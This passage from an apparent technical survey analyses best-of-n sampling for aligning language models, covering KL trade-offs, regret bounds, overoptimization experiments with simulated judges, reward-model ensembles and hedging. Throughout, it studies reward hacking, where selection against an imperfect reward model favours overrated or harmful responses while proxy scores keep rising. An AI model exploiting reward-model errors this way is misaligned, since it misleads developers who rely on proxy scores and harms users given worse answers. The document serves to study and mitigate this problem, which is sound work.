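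Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, with a reward that sums scores over successive contexts. This is closer to a real language model, which also reads a limited context. But a real context can span thousands of tokens and practically never repeats within a response, so the long-run frequencies on which the limit depends cannot converge. An additive reward also cannot represent cases where one false statement spoils an otherwise good answer.

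Yang and colleagues also compared the methods numerically, using random reference and reward distributions. With more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL between best-of-n and the optimal policy never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The choice of reward may explain part of the close agreement for large sets. The reward was the logarithm of a randomly generated probability. If those probabilities came from a uniform distribution before rescaling, the reward would be nearly linear in log u, the case in which best-of-n and tilting coincide.

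### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n, which picks at random among the n candidates, gets closer to the tilted policy by using the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It returns candidate i with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / [exp(r_1/λ) + … + exp(r_n/λ)]

The temperature λ controls the choice among finished candidates and is separate from the model's sampling temperature. A λ near zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives the reference policy. As n grows with λ fixed, the distribution of the chosen candidate approaches the tilted policy with β = λ.

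The last limit follows from the probability of returning a particular response y, which is π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) multiplied by the expected value of 1/A. Here A is the average weight, exp(r/λ), in a batch that contains y and n − 1 fresh draws. In a large batch, A settles near its mean under the reference policy, which is the constant Z in the tilted policy. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the error that remains:

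KL(tilted policy ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

V is the variance of the weights under the reference policy divided by the square of their mean. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate is possible in general. V also equals the χ²-divergence of the tilted policy from the reference policy, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses to measure coverage. When good responses are rare under the reference policy, V is large and the method needs many draws.

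For rewards between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(1/(2λ)). With λ = 0.5, 14 draws are enough to guarantee an error below 0.1 nats, but with λ = 0.1 the same guarantee takes about 55,000. The bound grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so it provides no guarantee for ordinary best-of-n.

In the three-response example, the tilted policy has λ ≈ 0.43 and V ≈ 0.77, so soft best-of-50 comes within 0.015 nats of it. Four draws would not be enough at any temperature, because the tilted policy returns the top response 24% of the time and a batch of four contains that response only 19% of the time. Soft best-of-n can reach any point on the frontier between reward and KL, but it may need far more candidates than ordinary best-of-n.

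Phan and colleagues also prove that soft best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds that of the tilted policy it approximates. Because the temperature λ sets this limit, a developer can fix λ and add candidates without exceeding it.

A smaller limitation of ordinary best-of-n is that n must be a whole number. Without ties, it can produce a KL of 0.19 or 0.43 nats but nothing in between. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution and then runs best-of-n. The average n can be any value above one, so the method can reach the KL values in between. For uniformly distributed rewards, the case equivalent to maximizing win rate, it stays within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy at every setting. Like ordinary best-of-n, it uses only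 the ranking, so it doesn't help with skewed rewards.

### When the judge is not the reward model

All these comparisons use the same reward to select responses and to judge them. Some disagreement between the selecting reward and the judge is harmless. Suppose a person follows the reward model's ranking on 60% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest. A policy's win rate as judged by that person is then 0.6 times its win rate under the reward model, plus 0.2, so 80% becomes 68%. The same formula applies to every policy, so best-of-n remains as close to the optimum as before.

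The assumption excludes systematic disagreement between the reward model and people. If the reward model favours long answers and people don't, the optimal policy for people tilts toward their preferences, and neither best-of-n nor tilting by the reward model's scores is guaranteed to be close to it. In that case, the theorems show that best-of-n raises the proxy reward efficiently, but not how it affects the gold reward.

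Win rate also doesn't measure how much better one response is than another. Gui and colleagues defend it by arguing that preference judgments alone determine the order of responses but not a scale. They accept that it is the wrong measure when rewards have absolute sizes. A Bradley-Terry reward model does put score differences on a scale, but only if its formula describes how people choose.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also reaches a mixed conclusion, using a different analysis. It studies algorithms that can only sample responses and score them, and measures how far each falls short of a better policy. Best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the shortfall is measured in win rate, but suboptimal when it is measured in expected reward. The paper argues that win rate is often the more natural goal in practice, so advice to avoid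 best-of-n may be overstated.

### Whether KL is the right price

Researchers want a low KL because they take it as a sign that the model has kept its other abilities, a reason Beirami and colleagues give explicitly. But KL is a single number for the whole distribution of responses, so two policies with the same KL from the reference may have changed in very different ways.

Gui and colleagues found this in experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summarization and dialogue. DPO and a related method, IPO, nearly doubled the average response length at settings where their win rates matched those of a model trained to imitate best-of-n. The estimated KL did not reflect these differences in length. KL is hard to estimate for text, and a model trained with a penalty on the estimate may learn to exploit its errors. Best-of-n avoids that problem because it never optimizes against an estimate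 of KL. It can still favor longer answers, though. If the reward model scored only length, best-of-8 would always return the longest of the eight responses.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied overoptimization with a simulated judge, likewise warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

KL also doesn't measure computation. In the win-rate table, the threshold procedure has a higher KL than best-of-n at the same win rate, but it needs fewer draws. It reaches an 80% win rate with an average of 2.5 draws per prompt, compared with four for best-of-n, and a 94.1% win rate with 8.5 draws, compared with 16. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n gives the better trade-off between reward and KL, while drawing until a response passes the threshold raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

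## What theory predicts when the reward model is wrong

The optimality results above assume that the judge agrees with the reward model that picks the response. When the reward model makes mistakes, a larger batch of candidates is more likely to contain a good response, but also more likely to contain a bad one with a mistakenly high score. Two recent analyses find that the harm can outweigh the benefit when n is large, but they differ on whether best-of-n, with a well-chosen n, is as good as any other way of using the same reward model.

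### A rare, overrated response

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of response to some prompt, and the reward model gets only the rarest kind wrong.

| Kind of response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Overrated | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0 |

This reward model orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly, and its mean squared error is only 0.001. But best-of-n returns the overrated response whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n. It returns an ordinary response only if all n draws are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.899^n. The last column below gives the win rate against the reference policy according to the gold reward.

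| n | Overrated response returned | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward | Gold win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 62% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 84% |
| 37 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 91% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 89% |
| 1000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 5000 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1% |

The gold reward peaks at n = 37, and by n = 1000 it is lower than if we had taken the first draw. The proxy reward rises in every row, so a developer who watches only the proxy would not see the decline.

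### Coverage and the limit for any method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how close an algorithm can get to a good policy when it has only an imperfect reward model. In their "sample-and-evaluate" setting, the algorithm draws responses from the reference policy and receives each one's proxy reward and its probability under that policy. They measure the algorithm's efficiency by the number of responses it draws. The algorithm has no access to the gold reward r*, which lies between 0 and a maximum R.

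They measure the reward model's error on the reference policy's own responses:

ε² = average of (r − r*)² over draws from π_ref

They measure success by regret, the expected gold reward of a comparator policy π* minus that of the algorithm. The comparator can be any policy, but competing with it is hard if it favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The coverage coefficient makes this precise:

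C = average of π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over draws from π*

In the example above, a comparator that always returns a good response has a ratio of 1/0.1, so C = 10. A comparator identical to the reference policy has C = 1. A high C means poor coverage. C is one more than the χ²-divergence, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* uses to measure coverage.

No algorithm in this setting can guarantee regret much below √(Cε²), however many responses it draws. Huang and colleagues prove this by fixing the algorithm's output distribution π̂ and then choosing the gold reward, which is legitimate because the algorithm has no access to the gold reward. They make the gold reward differ from the proxy in proportion to (π* − π̂)/π_ref, which places the errors where they increase the algorithm's regret most. An algorithm that stays close to the reference policy then earns less gold reward than some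 distant comparator, by a margin of order √(Cε²), and one that moves far away earns less than the reference policy itself by a similar margin.

### What best-of-n can guarantee

For best-of-n with n large enough relative to C, Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ R C log(R/ε)/n + √(nε²)

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's. To derive it, they imagine a classical rejection sampler that imitates π* using the same batch. Best-of-n picks the highest proxy reward in the batch, so on the proxy it does at least as well as the imitator.

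The second term accounts for the proxy's error. Let w be the factor by which best-of-n multiplies a response's reference probability. The average error on the responses that best-of-n returns is the average of w|r − r*| under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε times the square root of the average of w². Since w never exceeds n and averages 1, the average of w² is at most n, which gives the bound √(nε²).

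Choosing n to balance the two terms gives an n of order (RC log(R/ε)/ε)^(2/3) and a regret bound that shrinks like ε^(2/3). The lower limit on regret for any method shrinks faster, like ε. Ignoring logarithms, making the reward model's typical error 100 times smaller would reduce that limit by a factor of 100 but the best-of-n bound by a factor of only about 22.

A tighter proof would not remove the growth with n, as a simple example shows. Suppose the reward model overrates a group of responses with total probability 1/n by ε√n each and scores everything else correctly. Its mean squared error is ε². A batch of n contains at least one of these responses about 63% of the time, and if they have the highest proxy rewards, best-of-n selects one and loses something like ε√n. The loss can grow this way only until ε√n reaches the full range of rewards.

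Huang and colleagues prove that regret of this order can occur even when coverage is good. They also show that for every n there is a case with regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms, so this slower rate is the best that best-of-n can guarantee when n is set from C and ε alone. The difficult case may depend on n, so a developer who can measure gold reward on the actual task may find an n that works much better than the guarantee.

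### When answers are simply right or wrong

Best-of-n has a stronger guarantee if the comparator never gives any response more than C∞ times its reference probability. This condition is stricter than a bound on C, which limits only the average ratio. The guarantee becomes

regret ≲ R exp(−n/C∞) + √(nε²)

and a well-chosen n brings the regret down to √(C∞ε²), apart from a logarithmic factor. This matches the best possible dependence on ε.

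Tasks with right-or-wrong answers fit this case. If 5% of the reference policy's answers are correct, the natural comparator is the reference policy restricted to those answers. This comparator multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 20, so C and C∞ are both 20. The exponential in the first term, exp(−n/20), is then close to 0.95^n, the chance that a batch of n answers contains no correct one. For open-ended text, C∞ can be enormous even when C is small, because a comparator may greatly increase the probability of a few responses that contribute little to the average.

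### The chi-squared-regularized alternative

In best-of-n, n controls both how widely the algorithm searches and how much it relies on the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these roles in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second parameter, β. It approximates the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward minus β times the χ²-divergence from the reference policy. They use this divergence because it measures a policy's C, and the Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that the policy's average reward error is at most ε√C.

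The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, (r − λ)/β) over the batch equals 1.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), so that anything scoring below λ gets zero.
4. Go through a second batch of n draws in order, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, the largest possible weight.
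5. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, return one further draw from the reference policy.

In the example with the overrated response, β = 0.04 puts the cutoff at about 0.505. An ordinary response gets weight 0, a good one 9.9 and the overrated one 12.4. The overrated response scores only slightly higher than a good one, so it gets only slightly more weight, and the policy returns it 1.2% of the time. The average gold reward is 0.89, above the 0.86 that best-of-n reaches at its peak, and drawing more responses doesn't reduce it. But the method still depends on β, and at β = 0.0001 only the overrated response gets any weight.

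With enough draws for a given β, the guarantee is

regret ≲ √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

The last two terms are the losses from too much caution and too little, respectively. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal and achieves the best possible rate. This choice requires on the order of 1/ε draws, compared with ε^(−2/3) for best-of-n with the optimal n. For ε = 0.001, that means about 1,000 draws instead of 100, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. The guarantee does not weaken as n grows, but actual performance can still fall if it started above the guaranteed level.

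A KL penalty would be much harder to implement this way, because classical rejection sampling from the exponentially tilted policy may need on the order of exp(R/β) draws instead of R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, that is about 70 billion draws instead of 25.

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on mathematics and chemistry questions, using small open models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 responses per prompt and repeatedly drew batches from this pool. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set.

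| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8192 | GSM8K, χ²-regularized | MATH, best-of-8192 | MATH, χ²-regularized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1 | +4.2 | −20.1 | +10.3 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 | +47.5 | +46.2 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 | +133.1 | +129.6 |
| ArmoRM | +63.7 | +53.2 | +102.1 | +91.4 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, heavy selection made answers worse than a single draw, and regularization prevented this. With ArmoRM, the largest, regularization reduced accuracy. For one GSM8K prompt that the team examined, every wrong answer scored below ArmoRM's highest-scoring correct answer, so the top-scoring answer in a large enough batch would always be correct.

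The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because the table shows it at its best β but shows best-of-n at a fixed n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well tuned. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is near-optimal. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore support the warning about large n, but they don't test the claim that tuned best-of-n is suboptimal.

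### Measuring success by win rate

Adam Block, one of the paper's authors, returned to the question with Ved Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They keep the sampling setting but now measure success by the win rate against the reference policy under the gold reward. They also change the measure of the reward model's error to ε_pw, which is how often the model disagrees with the gold reward about which of two responses from the reference policy is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. In the example, ε_pw is about 0.002.

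They argue that pairwise error suits best-of-n better than squared error does. Doubling every proxy score changes the squared error but leaves both the pairwise error and the choice of response unchanged. Developers also train reward models on comparisons, so they never observe the numerical gold rewards needed to calculate squared error.

Sriraman and Block also use a more flexible measure of coverage, the E_M-divergence:

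E_M = average of max(0, π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − M) over draws from π_ref

This divergence is the share of the comparator's probability that a policy must miss if it can't multiply any reference probability by more than M. For the comparator that always returns a good response, E_4 = 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 0.6. A policy that quadruples the probability of good responses still returns them only 40% of the time and misses the other 60%. The divergence is zero at M = 10.

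Their bound on best-of-n's regret in win rate is

regret ≲ n ε_pw log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/ε_pw)

The first term again grows with n, for much the same reason. Best-of-n multiplies any probability by at most n, so the reward model's disagreements with the gold reward become at most n times as common among the winners. This time, though, no algorithm can do much better. Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound of the same form for every method in the setting, which makes tuned best-of-n nearly optimal for win rate. They also show that the number of draws is close to the minimum, since some comparators require about M draws even when the reward model is perfect.

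To prevent the decline at large n, they propose a variant that limits how selective the algorithm can be:

1. Choose M, which sets the selection pressure.
2. Draw n responses and rank them by proxy reward, breaking ties at random.
3. Keep the top n/M responses, rounding up.
4. Return one of these at random.

If n is at most M, the algorithm keeps only the top response, which is ordinary best-of-n. With M = 10 and n = 200, it picks at random from the top 20. As n grows, its output approaches a random draw from the top 1/M of the reference distribution. Beirami and colleagues' procedure draws responses until one passes a threshold. It produces this limiting distribution if the threshold is the cutoff for the top 1/M.

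The variant's regret is at most of order E_M + M ε_pw + 1/n. Extra draws only reduce this bound, because the error term depends on M instead of n. In the example, with M = 10 and many draws, the variant returns a good response 99% of the time and the overrated one 1% of the time, for a gold win rate of 94%. With M = 1000, it would return only the overrated response, so the developer still has to choose M well. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant choice when a developer doesn't need protection against large n.

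Similar guarantees hold for win rates against another model, as on public leaderboards that use a strong opponent. They require that the opponent give no response more than L times the probability the reference model gives it, and the error term grows by a factor of L.

### Why both results hold

The two papers reach different conclusions because they measure different losses. Suppose the overrated response in the example is dangerous advice with a gold reward of −100 instead of 0. The order of the responses stays the same, so the pairwise error is still 0.002 and best-of-37 still has a win rate of 91%. But its average gold reward falls from 0.86 to −2.8, far below the reference policy's 0.44. The analysis by Huang and colleagues accounts for this danger because it uses the mean squared error, which rises from 0.001 to about 10.

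Conversely, if most responses are almost equally good, tiny scoring errors can change their ranking. The pairwise error is then large even though the squared error is small. A developer who picks the wrong response in this case loses very little.

Sriraman and Block explain that the lower bounds in the earlier paper rely on rare responses with large differences in reward, which hardly affect win rate. They suggest that the suboptimality is an artifact of the earlier assumptions. That seems too strong for tasks where a rare bad answer does serious harm. Their appendix shows that, with unbounded rewards, a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected reward for any algorithm. But they also prove that the χ²-regularized method can have many times the regret of their variant when the goal is win rate. On right-or-wrong tasks, win rate and expected reward are equivalent up to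 scale, and both papers show that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal.

### How large the errors can get

A single error figure doesn't show how often very large errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

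Their results on selection concern a policy that returns a random response from those scoring above t, with X and V independent. If X has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with V, the average of V among accepted responses returns to its original value as t rises, so extreme selection does not improve V on average. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, this average grows without bound.

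The same limits apply to best-of-n when no scores tie. Given the second-highest score in a batch, the winner is a random draw from all possible responses that score above it. Best-of-n is therefore an average of threshold policies whose thresholds rise with n.

Suppose true quality V is normal with standard deviation 1. If the error X is also normal with standard deviation 1, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The true gain is 1.66 at n = 64 and 2.7 at n = 10,000, so more selection keeps helping. If X instead exceeds t with probability 1/t² for every t above 1, the true gain at n = 10,000 is only about 0.03, because the winner is almost always a response with a very large error and roughly average quality. An exponential tail is the boundary between these cases, and if X is exponential with mean 1, the true gain levels off at 1.

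Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty used in reinforcement learning. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. With the 1/t² tail, for instance, responses with errors above a million have reference probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

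One proposed remedy is to use a bounded reward function. A bounded function that preserves the ranking, such as the sigmoid, doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Giving every score above a cutoff the same value does help, because best-of-n then picks at random among the responses above the cutoff. With a large batch, this is nearly the variant that Sriraman and Block propose.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The reward distributions looked roughly normal, except that the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences that Starling overrated. The best one they found scored only about two points above average, so a policy that produced it 1% of the time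 would gain less than 0.03 in reward. Because the sequence was so improbable, that policy would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats.

These tests measure the tail of the whole score, so they suggest light-tailed error but don't establish it. Light tails also guarantee continued improvement only when error is independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption seems to fail in practice. In the opening example, no score exceeds 1, so the tail is as light as possible, but the worst response has the largest error and best-of-5000 ends up far below the reference policy. Independent heavy-tailed error would only have returned quality to the reference policy's level.

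## Experiments with a simulated judge

When a reward model makes mistakes, gold reward can peak at some n and then fall. Predicting the peak from theory requires knowing how large the mistakes are and which responses they affect. Finding it with human raters would take an enormous number of judgments, because responses chosen at neighbouring values of n differ only slightly in quality. Researchers have therefore run experiments in which a large reward model replaces the human raters. It can score millions of responses, and its scores are defined as the true rewards.

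### The design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern that later experiments follow:

1. Take a large reward model trained on human comparisons and treat its scores as gold rewards.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy and label the one with the higher gold reward as preferred.
3. Train smaller proxy reward models on these labels.
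4. Optimize against a proxy, with best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and record the gold reward of the resulting responses.

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The team generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% for validation. In most experiments the reference policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The team shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the reference policy averaged zero and the standard deviation was one.

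### Scores for every n from one pool

Gao and colleagues scored every n from one pool of responses using the subset average introduced earlier, which Nakano and colleagues had described for WebGPT. The average is unbiased because any n responses from a pool of independent draws form a valid best-of-n batch.

Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the N responses to a prompt from the lowest proxy score to the highest, and let g_i be the gold reward of the response in position i. That response wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The estimate is therefore

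Σ g_i × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

One pool of answers is enough to estimate the gold reward for every n up to the size of the pool. For example, the four answers about autumn leaves are A, D, B and C, from lowest to highest proxy score. The true answers A, B and C each have a gold reward of 1, and the false answer D has a gold reward of 0. For n = 1, the estimated gold reward is 3/4. For n = 2, the answers have weights 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 in that order, so the estimate is 5/6. For n = 3, it is 1, because D never has the highest proxy score in a batch of three.

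In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a small correction for repeated responses by giving each distinct response the weight [C(E, n) − C(L, n)] / C(N, n), where E is the number of pool members that score at or below it and L is the number that score strictly below it.

The estimate gets noisier as n approaches the size of the pool. The top response has weight n/N, so at n = N the estimate for that prompt depends on a single response. Researchers compensate by averaging over many prompts.

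### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, which they calculated from n with the standard formula. For best-of-n, the curves fit

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning with PPO, they fit

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The team chose the best-of-n formula using only data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Predicting new results is stronger evidence than fitting existing data, since a flexible curve can match almost any set of points. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near the origin, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried gave worse fits or extrapolations.

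The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A figure caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the value of d at the maximum.) If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or n of about 150.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
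| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, the peak is very broad. Any n between about 17 and 2,800 gives at least 90% of the maximum gain, and gold reward doesn't return to its starting level until n reaches about 24 million. A developer with this reward model would lose little gold reward by choosing n = 32 instead of 150.

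The best n is also very sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 doubles the maximum gold reward and moves the peak from 150 draws to about 24 million. Best-of-147 would still reach three quarters of the new maximum. Estimating the exact peak therefore matters less than avoiding an n that is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

The smooth rise and fall of the curve appears only in the average over many prompts. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one of the small proxies selected "A sponge" at n = 10, with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it selected a pothole as the answer, with a gold reward of 0.55.

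### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the highest gold reward attainable with a proxy of a given size.

More preference data also raised gold reward, though less predictably. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed barely better than chance, whatever their size. Quadrupling the data with new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to overoptimization, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more data.

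A 6-billion-parameter reference policy gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, since its answers were better to begin with. Policy size otherwise made little difference. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so these results can't establish a trend.

Gao and colleagues connect α and β to two kinds of error. They attribute the shortfall in the linear term to independent noise in the proxy, which slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it, as in the earlier example with normal errors. They suggest that gold reward falls because heavy selection finds responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true in training, and then give high scores to answers that are far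 too long. The explanation fits the curves, but the experiments didn't isolate either kind of error.

### Reinforcement learning under the same judge

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same stage of optimization. Its gold reward both rose and fell more slowly per nat. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL grows with log n. Each PPO step modifies the policy from the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence from the starting point grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

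A graph with KL on the horizontal axis can therefore be misleading. At low KL it makes best-of-n look like the stronger optimizer, and at high KL it makes PPO look safer, although PPO may just have optimized the proxy less by that point. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimized. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly and add almost no KL.

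The two methods look much more alike at equal proxy reward. PPO at first earned less gold reward than best-of-n for the same proxy score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold reward. The result comes from one family of models with mostly default PPO settings, and a different configuration could change the size or even the direction of the gap.

At a given KL, adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The team saw signs that this finding depended on the training settings, so it is weak evidence against KL penalties in general.

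### How much data a large n needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of preference comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The gain in gold reward, they argue, grows like

√min(log M, K)

where K is the KL budget. More selection helps only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the amount of data.

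Aouad and colleagues use a simplified model in which every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and only a fraction p of all responses are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. By the bound on the maximum of normal variables, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The KL budget separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). They also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve a gain close to σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M)))) for large budgets.

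Real reward models generalize to responses they have never seen, but the independence assumption rules this out. The fraction p, which nobody can measure directly, is a rough substitute for that generalization.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from the Llama family and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

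With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten training-set sizes M. A curve in √M explained 80.3%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The peak clearly grows very slowly with data, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no clear difference between it and the √(log M) curve for these proxies. The test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the comparisons, the fits dropped to between 95% and 96%, below the 97% to 99% given in the paper's abstract.

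The larger training sets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the gain came from more comparisons or more varied prompts.

According to the theory, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. Best-of-n has a KL of about log n − 1 for large n, so n should grow in proportion to M. The construction that achieves the bound, however, needs n to grow only in proportion to √M. A developer who collects ten times as much preference data could therefore justify raising n by a factor of about three to ten. The rule doesn't give a starting value for n because p is unknown.

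That advice rests more on the theory than on the experiments, whose fits test the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs. The theory also predicts a plateau where Gao and colleagues saw a fall, because it assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data. With such a proxy, a larger n wastes draws but does no harm on average.

### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates a response, a second one may not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of several proxy reward models, again with a gold reward model as the judge. Mean optimization uses the average score, worst-case optimization uses the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance of the models' scores from their average.

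Suppose three models all give a good response 0.9, while a bad response gets 3.0 from one model and 0 from the other two. The bad response has the higher average, 1.0, so it wins under mean optimization. It loses under both cautious rules, because its worst-case score is 0 and subtracting a tenth of the variance lowers its average to 0.8.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500 on 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score. They saw no overoptimization with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but mean optimization did overoptimize when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. The best-of-n results don't rule out overoptimization beyond n = 12,500, which corresponds to about 8.4 nats.

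An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members share. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately. Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and so does running several complete reward models on every candidate. The paper proposes a design that needs less compute, in which the members share one language model, each has its own output layer, and the ensemble uses the lowest score. But sharing the model makes the members more likely to make the same mistakes.

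Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, calculate how much shared error matters in a simple case. Each of m models scores two possible answers, and the difference between the scores is normally distributed with mean 1 in favour of the right answer and standard deviation s. If the errors have correlation η, adding up the differences picks the right answer with probability

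Φ(√(m / (s²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 2, one model is right 69% of the time and nine independent models are right 93% of the time. If η = 0.5, nine models reach only 75%, and no number of models can exceed 76%.

### Hedging against a bad proxy

A developer can also keep a single reward model and rely on it less. Khalaf and colleagues, who proposed Best-of-Poisson, also developed HedgeTune, which uses a sample of responses with known gold rewards to find how much selection maximizes gold reward. It tunes n in ordinary best-of-n and the strength setting in related methods that have one.

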